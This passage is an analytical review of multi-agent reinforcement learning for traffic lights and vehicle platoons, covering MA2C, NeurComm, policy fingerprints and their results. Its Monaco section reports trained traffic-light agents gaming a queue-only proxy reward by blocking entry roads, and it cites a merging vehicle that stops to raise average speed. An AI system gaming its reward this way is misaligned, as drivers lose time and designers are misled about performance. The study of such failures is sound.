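If the batch has one more step after this one, with rewards of −8, −6 and −16, light A counts these as −8 − 4.5 − 9 = −21.5. If its critic predicts a return of −100 after that step, A's return is −24.25 + 0.99 × (−21.5) + 0.99² × (−100), or about −143.5. The 2020 method uses a return of the same form.

The argument for discounting by distance is based on how traffic moves. Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025), in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the assumption Chu, Chinchali and Katti made in 2020 that a light's next state depends only on the states and actions in its own neighbourhood. A's action can therefore affect C only through B, at least two steps later. By then, other lights have also affected C, so C's reward is a poor measure of whether A's choice was good. Giving C's reward less weight removes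 some of this noise from A's advantage.

The drawback is that the lights no longer have quite the same objective. Suppose A can choose a phase that improves its own reward by 5 and worsens C's by 8, a net loss of 3 for the network. With α = 0.75, C's loss counts for only 0.5625 × 8 = 4.5 in A's reward, so A gains 0.5 and learns to choose that phase. With α = 1, A's reward would fall by 3, so it would not learn to choose it.

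With a discount of 0.75, each light's reward also covers many more lights than it observes directly. A light in the corner of the grid has two neighbours, and the 22 lights beyond them carry about 73% of the total weight in its reward. MA2C gives the corner light information about those 22 only through their effect on its neighbours' measurements and probabilities.

### What a NeurComm message contains

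NeurComm lets information travel further. The code that accompanies the 2020 paper, *deeprl dist*, credits the idea to a method from quantum chemistry by Gilmer and colleagues, in which a neural network passes messages between the atoms of a molecule. In NeurComm the atoms become traffic lights. At each control step, light i sends its neighbours

mᵢ(t) = [ sᵢ(t), πᵢ(t−1), hᵢ(t−1) ]

These are its current measurements, its previous action probabilities and its previous hidden state. The light sends the message before it has decided what to do, so the latter two can only come from the step before. The receiving light uses its neighbours' messages to update its own hidden state:

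hᵢ(t) = gᵢ [ hᵢ(t−1), e_s( sᵢ(t), s_N(t) ), e_π( π_N(t−1) ), e_h( h_N(t−1) ) ]

Each e is an encoder, a single network layer that converts one kind of input into a vector. The function g is an LSTM, which combines the encoded inputs with the light's memory. Every light has its own encoders and LSTM.

The measurements reduce partial observability, as they did in MA2C. The fingerprints address non-stationarity. The hidden states contain information from the neighbours' earlier inputs, including what they received from lights further away.

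The fingerprint directly gives a light its neighbour's action probabilities, πⱼ(t−1). To compute them from the hidden state hⱼ(t−1), the light would also need the weights of the neighbour's actor, which the neighbour doesn't send and which keep changing during training. Chu and colleagues add that measurements and probabilities are sent separately because a hidden state alone would dilute them.

Duan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the parts of the message contain different information. Their 2025 method, BayesG, uses the same three kinds of input, but each light also learns which neighbours' messages to use at a given moment. When they based that selection on a single kind of input, hidden states worked better than measurements, and action probabilities were also informative, but the combination worked best. The experiment tests how a light selects its neighbours, so it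 doesn't measure what action probabilities add to NeurComm itself.

### Why the inputs are kept apart

NeurComm concatenates the encoded inputs, placing them end to end in one longer vector. CommNet averages the neighbours' hidden states, encodes the average and adds it to the encoded measurements. DIAL, as Chu and colleagues implement it, encodes the neighbours' messages without averaging them, but then also adds everything together.

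Adding two encoded inputs can make different situations look the same. Suppose one encoder turns a long queue into 3 and a short one into 1, and another turns "the neighbour will probably release cars" into 2 and "the neighbour will probably hold them" into 0. A long queue with cars unlikely to arrive gives 3 + 0 = 3, and a short queue with cars likely to arrive gives 1 + 2 = 3. The light may need a different phase in each case, but it receives the same sum. Concatenation keeps the two cases distinct, as (3, 0) and (1, 2).

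As with CommNet's averages, a network that adds vectors could learn to keep the two kinds of input in different positions, but concatenation separates them from the start. NeurComm's policy encoder also receives the western and eastern neighbours' probabilities in separate positions.

Keeping the inputs apart makes the networks larger. If each encoder outputs 64 numbers, the LSTM receives 192 inputs instead of 64, which doubles its number of weights (leaving out the bias terms) from 32,768 to 65,536. NeurComm also lacks CommNet's ability to handle any number of neighbours, because an encoder with four separate slots is built for four neighbours. This is a minor drawback for traffic lights, whose neighbours don't change, but it would matter more for vehicles that join and leave a platoon.

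### One control step

During training, a step of the NeurComm algorithm runs as follows:

1. Every light measures its traffic and sends its message to its neighbours.
2. Each light encodes the messages it has received, together with its own measurements, and updates its hidden state.
3. The actor turns the new hidden state into a probability for each phase, and the light draws one at random.
4. The critic estimates the return from the new hidden state and the phases that the neighbours have just drawn.
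5. The simulator runs the traffic for five seconds and returns each light's new measurements and reward.
6. The algorithm stores the step. Once it has a full batch, it computes the spatially discounted returns and the advantages, and updates all the networks.

The NeurComm critic in step 4 receives the actions the neighbours took, whereas the MA2C critic received their previous action probabilities. The idea of a critic that sees other agents' actions comes from Lowe and colleagues, who also proposed restricting it to a neighbourhood for large networks.

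Every method in the 2020 comparison had a critic that takes neighbours' actions as input. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020), which later used the same methods, confirms this and says that none of them has a central critic. Even the agents that exchange no fingerprints therefore have some protection against non-stationarity during training. A fingerprint may add less here than it would for agents whose critics observe nothing of the others' behaviour.

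### How far a measurement travels

According to Proposition 4.1 of the 2020 paper, each light's hidden state in NeurComm draws on information from the whole network, with a delay that grows with distance.

For example, in the row of lights A, B and C, B has links to A and C, but A and C have no link to each other. If C's detectors register a sudden queue at step t, C sends this measurement to B in the same step, and B includes it in its hidden state h_B(t). B sends that hidden state to A at step t + 1, so A receives information about C's queue one step after C measured it.

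The fingerprint arrives one step later because C computes its new probabilities at the end of step t, after it has sent its message. These probabilities reach B at t + 1 and A at t + 2.

| Step | Light that C's measurement from step t reaches | Light that C's probabilities from step t reach |
|---|---|---|
| t | B | none |
| t + 1 | A, inside B's hidden state | B |
| t + 2 | – | A, inside B's hidden state |

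A measurement from a light d links away arrives d − 1 steps late, and a fingerprint arrives d steps late. Opposite corners of the five-by-five grid are eight links apart, so with five-second steps a measurement arrives 35 seconds late and a fingerprint 40 seconds late. Information still moves faster than the cars it describes if the intersections are more than 100 metres apart, because no car travels more than 100 metres in five seconds. More rounds of messages within each step, as in CommNet, would shorten the delay, but each round takes time and bandwidth.

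The proposition concerns what a hidden state depends on, and it doesn't guarantee that much of the information survives. B's hidden state has to hold B's own memory, its measurements, and whatever it has received from C and any other neighbours. B receives C's five probabilities exactly, but A receives them only to the extent that B's network has learned to preserve them. In NeurComm, therefore, only direct neighbours share policies in the strict sense, and information from agents further away arrives through learned communication.

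### Gradients that pass from light to light

The other claim in the proposition is that each light learns to write messages that improve the performance of all the other lights. It follows from the differentiable channel. B's hidden state at step t is an input to A's hidden state at t + 1, so A's loss L_A at t + 1 depends on the weights λ_B of B's encoders:

∂L_A(t+1)/∂λ_B = ∂L_A(t+1)/∂h_A(t+1) · ∂h_A(t+1)/∂h_B(t) · ∂h_B(t)/∂λ_B

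An example with single numbers shows how the update works. B counts 10 cars, multiplies the count by a weight of 0.2, and sends 2. A multiplies this by 3 and gets 6, but its loss would be lowest at 9. A's loss is half the squared error, or 4.5, and its derivative with respect to B's weight is −3 × 3 × 10 = −90. With a learning rate of 0.0005, B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.245, its message becomes 2.45, and A's loss falls to about 1.4. The update changes B's message to reduce A's error, even though the calculation doesn't use B's own loss.

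C's weights receive gradients from A in the same way, through B, even though C and A don't communicate directly. C's hidden state from the first step of a batch doesn't reach A until the third step, so 118 of A's 120 losses can affect C's weights. For agents at opposite corners of the grid, 112 of the 120 losses can.

The receivers' errors can change only some parts of a message. Gradients cannot alter a measurement, because it comes from the detectors. They also cannot alter the fingerprint if training treats past probabilities as data, as the pseudocode for BayesG does by storing them in the batch with the measurements, actions and rewards. In that case, a light's fingerprint changes only if the light acts differently. Gradients from other lights can reshape only its hidden state, which can come to represent whatever improves the training objective.

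The sender's own actor and critic also take the hidden state as input, so the sender's loss shapes it too, and it may have to be a compromise between the information the light needs to keep and the information its neighbours need to receive. The proposition shows that the gradients reach the sender, but not that training converges or that the final messages are good. Because the losses are based on the measured reward, the messages can at best help the lights score well on that reward.

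Pretorius and colleagues looked at whether such training makes agents more cooperative. In their simulation, four agents each control a valve on a shared water supply. An agent's reward is based on the water it delivers to its own sector, plus α times its neighbours' rewards. They labelled a trained policy cooperative if it kept the valve closed more than 35% of the time, and greedy if it did so less than 25% of the time. They then combined both kinds of policy and measured what each agent earned.

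With α = 0.1, NeurComm was the only one of seven methods under which no agent had an incentive to switch from cooperation to greed. With α = 0, NeurComm no longer had an equilibrium in which full cooperation was best both for each agent and for the group, although DIAL and CommNet had one. Passing gradients between agents evidently does not make up for rewards that ignore the neighbours.

Agents that shared fingerprints without a differentiable channel behaved much like those that shared less. With α = 1, they earned the most when some of them were greedy, while agents under the three protocols with differentiable channels earned the most when all cooperated. This suggests that the channel mattered more than the fingerprints, but the evidence is weak because the environment was very simple and some payoff estimates came from samples with almost no variation.

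### What the lights still need after training

The algorithm uses the critics, the rewards and the neighbours' chosen phases only during training, to compute the advantage. Gradients are also needed only then. After training, each intersection needs just the encoders, the LSTM and the actor, plus a connection to the neighbouring lights.

The simulator keeps all lights in step during training, but in execution each light runs its own loop. It measures its traffic, sends its message, and waits a fixed time for its neighbours' messages. It then updates its hidden state, samples a phase, and pauses until the next control step. All stored values start at zero. If a message does not arrive in time, the light presumably uses the last one it received, so that neighbour's fingerprint is older than any used in training.

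Once the weights are fixed, the neighbours' policies no longer change, so the original reason for sending fingerprints no longer applies. A fingerprint then contains only the neighbour's likely choice in the present traffic. A light could in principle learn to infer this from the neighbour's hidden state, since the actor that maps hidden states to action probabilities is also fixed. But the lights cannot simply stop sending fingerprints, because their networks were trained with them as inputs.

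Chu and colleagues also compare how much agents have to send under each method. An example is a light with 12 measurements (two for each of six lanes), five phases, and the 64 hidden units they used. FPrint is their name for agents that share measurements and fingerprints, as in MA2C, and ConseNet is their version of Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Method | Contents of each message | Numbers per message |
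|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic, ConseNet | measurements | 12 |
| FPrint | measurements, fingerprint | 17 |
| CommNet | measurements, hidden state | 76 |
| NeurComm | measurements, fingerprint, hidden state | 81 |

ConseNet's agents also exchange critic parameters during training. Chu and colleagues list DIAL at the same size as NeurComm, but elsewhere they describe it as sending no fingerprints, which would make its size 76.

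The fingerprint makes up only 5 of NeurComm's 81 numbers, while the hidden state makes up 64. FPrint differs from the independent learners only by the fingerprint, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing action probabilities. NeurComm differs from CommNet in both the fingerprint and the way it combines its inputs, so a gain over CommNet could come from either.

Chu and colleagues, Pretorius and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues all class FPrint as "non-communicative" because it has no learned message channel. This label can obscure the fact that, on a real street, an FPrint light would still have to send its measurements and five probabilities to its neighbours every five seconds.

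## What policy sharing added in traffic grids and vehicle platoons

MA2C and NeurComm both did well in traffic simulations, but each combines fingerprints with other changes, so their results don't show how much the fingerprints helped. The best evidence of that comes from FPrint, a comparison method in Chu, Chinchali and Katti's 2020 experiments. Traffic lights that used FPrint got a slightly better return than lights that shared only measurements, but they caused longer delays. In a platoon of vehicles, FPrint prevented most collisions.

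### MA2C on the grid and in Monaco

In 2019, Chu and colleagues trained MA2C on the five-by-five grid for one million steps, or about 1,400 simulated hours of heavy traffic. Each hour begins with three major and three minor streams of cars. After 15 minutes, these start to fade and streams in the opposite direction build up, so a light cannot do well with one fixed pattern.

MA2C was compared with four other controllers. IA2C is the same actor-critic method without MA2C's additions. IQL-LR is an independent Q-learner with a linear model, and IQL-DNN is one with a deep network. Greedy doesn't learn, and gives green to whichever phase serves the most approaching cars. The controllers were also tested on a map of 30 real intersections in Monaco, where each light has two to six phases. The table shows the total reward of all lights per step, averaged over the test episodes.

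| Controller | Grid | Monaco |
|---|---|---|
| MA2C | −414 | −31.4 |
| IA2C | −845 | −54.6 |
| Greedy | −972 | −41.8 |
| IQL-LR | −1,409 | −109.8 |
| IQL-DNN | failed to learn, not tested | −151.8 |

The two columns are not comparable because Chu and colleagues dropped waiting times from the reward and the traffic lights' measurements for Monaco. They did this to make the returns easier to predict.

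MA2C's penalty was 51% smaller than IA2C's on the grid and 42% smaller in Monaco. Although the reward in Monaco no longer counted drivers' waiting time, the average trip there was delayed by 114 seconds under MA2C, compared with 144 under Greedy and 165 under IA2C. MA2C was also the only learning method to earn a better reward than Greedy in Monaco. Chu and colleagues concluded that any such controller needs a great deal of care before it runs real traffic lights.

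On the grid, MA2C let longer queues form early in the hour, while the roads were fairly quiet, and then cleared the peak faster. In Monaco, the other controllers apparently sent as many cars as possible from the outer intersections towards the centre, which then jammed. MA2C spread the traffic more evenly, which Chu and colleagues credit to the fingerprints.

Their experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because MA2C differs from IA2C in three ways: it adds the fingerprints, gives less weight to distant lights' rewards, and multiplies the neighbours' measurements by 0.75 before they enter the network. An IA2C light has to learn from the total reward of 25 or 30 intersections, most of which it barely affects. A less noisy reward could account for much of the gap even if the fingerprints did nothing.

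### The fingerprint by itself

The 2020 experiments come closer to separating these effects. Chu and colleagues ran six algorithms on a grid of 25 traffic lights. Agents exchange learned messages in DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm, but not in IA2C, FPrint or ConseNet. Each algorithm trained for one million steps and then controlled the lights in 50 test episodes.

The name IA2C is misleading here because the agents use their neighbours' measurements and, in training, their actions. Pretorius and colleagues therefore renamed the method NA2C, for "networked", and kept the name IA2C for agents that exchange nothing. Comparing FPrint with this version of IA2C thus measures what fingerprints add for lights that already have much information about their neighbours.

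| Method | Fingerprints | Learned messages | Return | Delay per vehicle at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurComm | yes | yes | −136.1 | 68 s |
| FPrint | yes | no | −155.9 | 415 s |
| IA2C | no | no | −160.2 | 376 s |
| CommNet | no | yes | −165.1 | 111 s |

FPrint's return was better than IA2C's by 4.3, or less than 3%. This is much less than the 51% by which MA2C had beaten the 2019 version of IA2C on a grid of the same size. The 2020 version of IA2C was stronger because its critics took the neighbours' actions as input, and Chu and colleagues also applied spatial discounting to the methods without learned messages. The fingerprints probably accounted for only a small part of MA2C's earlier lead, though the comparison is rough because other training details also changed between the two papers.

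NeurComm beat CommNet by a much wider margin. Its penalty was 18% smaller and its delays were 39% shorter. Fingerprints may have contributed, but the two methods also combine their inputs differently, so the comparison does not show how much.

### Better returns, longer delays

The average vehicle waited 39 seconds longer under FPrint than under IA2C, an increase of 10%. CommNet had the worst return of the four methods in the table but the second-shortest delay.

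Queue lengths and delays can diverge like this because a queue count does not record how long each car has waited. Suppose a light holds one car on a side street for ten minutes. That car adds one to the queue at each of 120 five-second steps. If 120 cars instead wait five seconds each, the total over time is the same, but the average delay is 5 seconds instead of 600. To the extent that a reward is based on queues, it is the same in both cases.

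FPrint was the better choice for short queues but IA2C was better for short waits, so it is hard to say whether FPrint's better return was an improvement. The mismatch between what the reward measured and what drivers need was much more serious in the 2020 Monaco test, where traffic lights that communicated kept cars out of the network.

Delays, however, stayed under two minutes with both methods that used learned messages and exceeded six minutes with both that didn't. Sharing action probabilities made no such difference, possibly because these fingerprints describe only a light's direct neighbours, while learned messages can pass on information about a jam several intersections away.

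### Eight vehicles in a row

The other 2020 test was cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which vehicles in a platoon exchange messages and adjust their speeds automatically. Chu and colleagues simulated eight vehicles that try to keep a 20-metre gap and a speed of 15 metres per second. Each vehicle communicates with those ahead and behind, and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds.

The agents do not choose an acceleration directly, because a learner that explores at random could easily cause a crash. A standard car-following formula computes it from two errors:

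acceleration = a · (speed suited to the gap − own speed) + b · (speed of the vehicle ahead − own speed)

The agent chooses the gains a and b, each either 0 or 0.5, so it has four actions. Suppose a vehicle drives at 18 metres per second, 20 metres behind a vehicle driving at 17, and the suitable speed for that gap is 15. The vehicle holds its speed if both gains are 0. It brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared if only a is 0.5, at 0.5 if only b is 0.5, and at 2 if both are.

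A fingerprint in the platoon therefore consists of four probabilities. FPrint agents also receive the sender's measurements, and with both they can predict fairly well what the vehicle ahead is about to do. The probabilities alone are of little use, because the same gains make a vehicle brake when it is too close and accelerate when it is too far back.

Chu and colleagues used two scenarios. In Catch-up, the first vehicle starts too far back and has to close the gap while the others follow. In Slow-down, the whole platoon starts too fast and has to brake to 15 metres per second over the first 30 seconds. Slow-down is harder because every vehicle has to brake at a rate that suits the vehicles around it.

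FPrint achieved the best return of all six algorithms in both scenarios.

| | FPrint | NeurComm | IA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in Catch-up | −57.8 | −94.6 | – |
| Return in Slow-down | −697.9 | −934.7 | – |
| Slow-down episodes with a collision, out of 50 | 8 | 13 | 50 |

A collision costs every vehicle a penalty of 1,000, so the Slow-down returns depend heavily on how many episodes ended in one.

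The comparison with IA2C is the strongest result for policy sharing in either paper. Using the same measurements and the same kind of critic, the platoon crashed in every test without fingerprints but got through 42 of 50 with them. That is a large difference for four extra numbers per neighbour, although a 16% collision rate is still too high for any real platoon to operate.

Fingerprints helped here but hardly at all on the grid, perhaps partly because of the message delay. A fingerprint is one step old when it arrives, which means five seconds for a traffic light and a tenth of a second for a vehicle. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle moves 1.5 metres in that tenth of a second, so the probabilities it sent are still likely to be accurate. A wrong guess about a neighbour also does more harm in a platoon, where it can end in a collision and not just a longer queue. Neither explanation has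 direct support, since Chu and colleagues did not vary the delay.

NeurComm's results are harder to explain, because its agents receive the same fingerprints as FPrint's plus a learned message, which they could in principle learn to ignore and do at least as well as FPrint's. But a larger network with more inputs takes more training, and the gradients that pass between agents make each agent's updates depend on the others'. In a row of eight vehicles, the extra information may not have been useful enough to make up for these difficulties. The difference of five collisions could easily be due to chance, but FPrint's penalty in Catch-up was also 39% smaller.

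### When water runs short

Pretorius and colleagues compared the same methods on their shared water supply, where four agents each open or close a valve. This gives another direct comparison of agents with and without fingerprints.

An open valve uses 0.025 units of water per step, so four open valves use 0.1. The supply starts at 0.5 and refills at a constant rate, and the episode ends early if the supply runs out. At a refill rate of 0.03, four open valves would empty it in eight steps out of a possible 1,000. To keep the level steady, the agents would have to keep their valves closed 70% of the time on average, or 58% at a refill rate of 0.042.

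Pretorius and colleagues trained the agents at seven refill rates, weighting each neighbour's reward at a tenth of the agent's own. As water became scarcer, the agents generally learned to keep their valves closed for longer. But when the refill rate dropped from 0.042 to 0.03, FPrint agents showed markedly less restraint, even though they needed more. The same happened with the networked agents without fingerprints and the agents that exchanged nothing. Pretorius and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent takes what it can before the others do and all end up worse off.

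Fingerprints gave no visible protection against this, which fits the limit described for the A/B game. An agent that knows its neighbours will probably open their valves may do best to open its own while there is still water. In the platoon, by contrast, a vehicle that expects its neighbour to brake does best to brake too, and both benefit. The usefulness of a fingerprint seems to depend on whether an agent's best response to its neighbour also serves the group.

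### Adding one change at a time

Chu and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which of NeurComm's changes mattered, adding or removing parts of the method separately. They started with a protocol similar to the earlier differentiable ones, in which agents exchange measurements and hidden states and add the encoded inputs together. One variant concatenates the inputs instead. Another still adds them but includes the neighbours' fingerprints. NeurComm concatenates the inputs and includes the fingerprints.

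| | Inputs added | Inputs concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Without fingerprints | baseline | concatenation only |
| With fingerprints | fingerprints only | NeurComm |

With all four versions, one can compare agents with and without fingerprints in either column. This comparison is a much better test of fingerprints than NeurComm against CommNet. Unlike FPrint against IA2C, it also measures what fingerprints add when agents already have a learned channel.

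Chu and colleagues take the outcome as support for combining the two changes. However, they show it only as learning curves, which plot average return during training, and give no test returns, delays or collision counts for the two intermediate versions. The curves can suggest that a version learns faster or reaches a higher return, but they don't show how much of NeurComm's −136.1 on the grid is due to fingerprints, or whether fingerprints shortened delays.

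Learning curves can also be a poor guide to how a trained controller performs. On the 2019 grid, the linear Q-learner, IQL-LR, had a learning curve that ended about as high as MA2C's, but in the test episodes it had by far the worst result of the four controllers, −1,409 against MA2C's −414. Chu and colleagues suggested that IQL-LR's policy was too variable.

### Choosing how much distant rewards count

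The 2020 paper also lists the spatial discount factors that worked best for the different algorithms and scenarios. In 2019, Chu and colleagues had used 0.75. The choice matters a lot on a large grid. With 0.75, the reward of a light in the opposite corner, eight links away, counts for 10% of its full value. With 0.9 it counts for 43%, and with 1 it counts in full.

Chu and colleagues found that a well-chosen factor improved the learning curves of the methods without learned messages. Methods with learned messages tended to do best with a factor closer to 1. This makes sense if the difficulty is predicting rewards from places an agent cannot observe, since learned messages give the agent some information about those places and so let it use their rewards during training.

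Tuning each method separately is reasonable for finding the best controller, but it makes the methods harder to compare. Agents with different factors train on different objectives, even if they are all tested on the same total. A difference between NeurComm and FPrint can therefore come from the reward as well as from the messages. The comparison between FPrint and IA2C is less affected because neither has a learned channel, but the reward can be ruled out as a cause only where both used the same factor.

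Lowering the factor to make training easier also creates small conflicts of interest, like the one between lights A and C in the earlier example.

### How many times did each method train?

The MA2C figures come from 10 test episodes and the NeurComm figures from 50, but neither paper gives the number of training runs. Test episodes vary the traffic or the starting positions but use the same trained networks. A new training run starts from different random weights and explores differently, so it can produce quite different policies.

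If someone trained IA2C on the grid three times, the average returns might be −152, −160 and −167 (invented numbers). Fifty test episodes might show that the first set of networks is better than the third, even though the same method produced both. FPrint's actual return of −155.9 would fall within this range. More test episodes would not show whether FPrint is the better method, because they would only measure the same networks more precisely.

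FPrint's small advantage on the grid is therefore very uncertain, and so is its longer delay. The platoon result is more robust, since a drop from 50 collisions to 8 is unlikely to come from ordinary variation between runs. Still, IA2C crashed in every test, so it may have failed to learn the task. If it was trained only once, a second attempt might have gone better.

The original experiments, which used an old version of the traffic simulator SUMO, have been partly repeated once. The *deeprl dist* developers report on its page that they reran the traffic experiments in a newer version and that the paper's conclusions did not change. They published the new training curves for the grid and for Monaco. They did not rerun the platoon experiments, where fingerprints had made the most difference.

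## The Monaco test, where communicating lights kept cars out of the network

In 2020, Chu and colleagues also tested their six algorithms on 28 intersections from the street map of Monaco. Queues were shorter with NeurComm than with IA2C, but cars moved at less than walking pace and lost almost twice as much time on the average trip. The lights had apparently learned to keep cars out of the network, where no detector could count them.

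### Shorter queues and slower traffic

The proxy reward in this test depended only on queues, measured by detectors near the intersections. In 2019, Chu and colleagues left waiting times out of this reward and acknowledged that the lights would no longer explicitly learn to reduce delay.

The last column of the table gives NeurComm's result relative to that of IA2C, whose lights share only measurements.

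| | NeurComm | IA2C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −226.3 | −369.7 | penalty 39% smaller |
| Average queue | 1.27 vehicles | 1.93 vehicles | 34% shorter |
| Delay per vehicle at intersections | 221.1 s | 147.4 s | 50% longer |
| Average speed | 0.55 m/s | 2.36 m/s | 77% lower |
| Average trip delay | 569 s | 295 s | 93% longer |

NeurComm did better than IA2C on the quantity it trained on, but worse on every measure a driver would notice. The average speed of cars under NeurComm works out at 2 kilometres per hour. IA2C also did poorly, with an average speed of 8.5 kilometres per hour and almost five minutes lost per trip.

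In Monaco, IA2C's intersection delay was 74 seconds shorter than NeurComm's, so an appendix to the 2020 paper is wrong about this test when it describes NeurComm as the best method on intersection delay. That description fits the grid better, because learned messages reduced delays there.

### Cars that no detector counts

Cars enter the simulation on roads at the edge of the map, some of which are short. Chu and colleagues say the delays were long because the communicating lights blocked the short entry roads "on purpose". This caused a small queue on each blocked road but kept other cars out of the network.

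When an entry road is full, the simulator cannot insert the next car, so the car waits outside the map. Because it isn't on any road, it doesn't add to any queue.

Suppose 40 cars want to enter by a road with room for four. If the light at the end of that road is green long enough to let them all through, after a few minutes 16 have finished their trips and the other 24 are queuing, eight at each of three intersections further in. If the light stays red, four cars wait on the entry road and 36 wait outside the network.

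| | Light lets cars in | Light stays red |
|---|---|---|
| Finished trips | 16 | 0 |
| Cars queuing at the inner intersections | 24 | 0 |
| Cars queuing on the entry road | 0 | 4 |
| Cars waiting outside the map | 0 | 36 |
| Reward (minus the cars in queues) | −24 | −4 |
| Minus all cars that have not arrived | −24 | −40 |

Blocking the road improves the reward by 20, although 16 drivers who could have arrived are still waiting. A short blocked road adds little to the count, because a road with room for four cars can never add more than four. This may be why the problem appeared in Monaco and not on the grid.

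This also works only if the lights cooperate. Staying red makes the entry light's own queue grow from zero to four, while the benefit goes to the three inner lights. With a spatial discount factor of 0, the entry light would therefore let the cars in. With a factor of 0.9, and inner lights one, two and three links away, the 24 cars count for 8 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 19.5, in the entry light's reward. That is much more than the four cars added to its own queue, so it learns to stay red.

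The explanation also fits the low average speed, which is surprising because traffic should flow more freely with fewer cars in the network. The average includes cars standing on blocked entry roads. If ten cars stand still there while one drives through the centre at 6 metres per second, the average is 0.55 metres per second.

These averages do not show which lights stayed red. The *deeprl dist* code has a demonstration mode that could help to check this by displaying queue length and delay as the colour and thickness of each road.

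"On purpose" also doesn't imply that the lights planned anything. If showing a red light at a short entry road repeatedly had a positive advantage, training would have made that action more likely.

### When holding cars back is good control

Traffic engineers sometimes deliberately hold cars at the edge of a city centre, which they call perimeter control. The reason, as Chu and colleagues described it in 2019, is that more trips finish per minute as more cars enter a quiet network, but beyond a certain density each additional car lowers that number. *Perimeter Control with Heterogeneous Metering Rates for Cordon Signals* (2023) trains agents to do this, each regulating the rate at which cars may enter.

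Blocked entry roads alone are therefore not proof of a failure. In the example, a short red phase would help if it let 20 cars finish their trips in the time that 16 would otherwise have needed. MA2C may have achieved something like this on the 2019 map of Monaco. Its reward counted only queues, but it kept queues short and also completed more trips, at 0.67 per second compared with 0.62 for IA2C and 0.54 for the greedy controller.

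Trip delays nearly doubled under NeurComm on the 2020 map. If its lights had held cars back only long enough to keep the centre moving, delays should have fallen, or at least risen less.

### Reward gaming without a dishonest member

In Monaco, a fully cooperative group of traffic lights gamed its proxy reward. NeurComm's lights trained there with a spatial discount factor of 1, so all 28 had the same objective and none could gain at another's expense by misleading it. A light near the centre only had to transmit that its queue was growing, and a light at the edge only had to respond by staying red. Every message could have been accurate, so checking messages for false content would not have prevented the gaming.

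A single agent can exploit a traffic reward in much the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway where the designer wants short commutes but rewards the average speed of all cars. A learning vehicle on the slip road stops and never merges. Traffic on the motorway then flows at full speed, while the cars behind the stopped vehicle wait until the simulation ends. Unlike the cars outside the Monaco map, these waiting cars still count towards the average, but the motorway traffic raises it by more than they lower it.

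The Monaco failure is an example of what *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls scope misspecification, where the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a controller can push congestion onto local streets. In one of the paper's traffic experiments, the proxy was the speed of cars near a merge. Optimising it lowered the true reward, which dropped abruptly as the agents' neural networks grew larger.

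That finding suggests one way communication could matter. Blocking entry roads could also raise the reward of IA2C lights in Monaco, since they trained with a factor of 0.9. But a light at the edge received only its own measurements and its neighbours', so it would have been hard for it to learn that its red phases shortened queues several intersections away. Learned messages can transmit information about those queues, which makes the group better at raising its reward by any means, including blocking entry roads. Chu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

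### Did the fingerprints cause it?

Results from the other methods in the Monaco test give little evidence that policy sharing caused the blocked roads, even though NeurComm's messages contain policy fingerprints.

| Method | Fingerprints | Learned messages | Delay at intersections in Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | no | no | 147.4 s |
| FPrint | yes | no | moderately longer than IA2C's |
| CommNet, DIAL | no | yes | high |
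| NeurComm | yes | yes | 221.1 s |

CommNet and DIAL had high delays without using fingerprints, so fingerprints were not necessary for the effect. Fingerprints may still have contributed to it, since FPrint's delay was longer than IA2C's both here and on the grid. But the difference was moderate and could be due to chance.

In the 2019 Monaco experiment, by contrast, MA2C lights also exchanged fingerprints and trained on queues alone, but their average delay at intersections was 23.5 seconds, compared with 60.7 for IA2C. This shows that lights can share their policies and train on a queue reward without making drivers wait longer. It doesn't prove that fingerprints shorten delays, because MA2C differed from IA2C in other ways too. The two Monaco tests are also not directly comparable, because the 2019 test had 30 intersections and IA2C's average speed was more than twice as high as in 2020.

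The ablation cannot settle the question because its learning curves show only returns, and a version that blocked more roads could have had a better curve. The later rerun's curves have the same limitation.

NeurComm also used a different spatial discount factor in Monaco, where all the other methods used 0.9. Suppose a red light lowers the entry light's own reward by four points and shortens a queue three links away by five cars, worth one point each. With a factor of 1, the entry light gains one point overall and blocks the road. With 0.9, the five cars count for only 3.6 points, so the light lets traffic in. A group can therefore block more roads because its members give more weight to distant queues, regardless of what they send each other. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CommNet and DIAL had high delays with a factor of 0.9.

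In the Monaco test, groups of lights that communicated gamed their reward. The learned channel is the most likely contributor, since all three methods that had one also had high delays. The test does not show that sharing action probabilities leads to reward gaming.

### Trips missing from the average

The average trip delay of 569 seconds may understate the delay under NeurComm, because it may leave out the drivers who were delayed most. By default, SUMO writes a trip record only when a vehicle arrives, according to *TripInfo*, a page of the simulator's manual, so cars that are still on the road when the simulation ends, or that never entered the network, have no record. Even for cars that arrive, the record lists the time they waited to enter separately from the duration of the trip.

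The 2020 experiments may not have used this default. But in 2019, Chu and colleagues noted that trip delay was the only measure in their Monaco results that they had not calculated over all trips. If they did the same in 2020, the 569 seconds cover only cars that entered the network and completed their trips. In that case, the true gap between NeurComm and IA2C was probably larger than 93%, because NeurComm's lights were keeping cars out.

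An average over finished trips can be misleading. Suppose ten cars want to make a trip during one hour. Under one controller, all ten enter at once and arrive after 500 seconds. Under another, two enter at once and arrive after 400 seconds, while eight wait outside the network for the whole hour. The average is 500 seconds for the first controller and 400 for the second, so the second appears better.

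SUMO recommends adding up the time on the road and the time spent waiting to enter, for every vehicle in the input. By this measure, the first controller's total is 5,000 seconds and the second's is 2 × 400 + 8 × 3,600 = 29,600. Switching on records for unfinished trips is not enough to calculate these totals, because trip records only include vehicles that entered the network (Jakob, 2019, *question about tripInfo*, a reply on the SUMO mailing list). The waiting time of the other vehicles is in a separate summary.

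Some recent traffic research addresses this problem explicitly. *SelectLight* (2026) averages travel times over finished trips but also reports how many trips finished, which shows whether a controller leaves more trips incomplete. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) measures travel time from the scheduled departure and counts a car that never enters the network as travelling until the test ends. According to the paper, even this measure tends to favour controllers that leave cars waiting, because it stops counting when the test ends rather than when those cars would have arrived.

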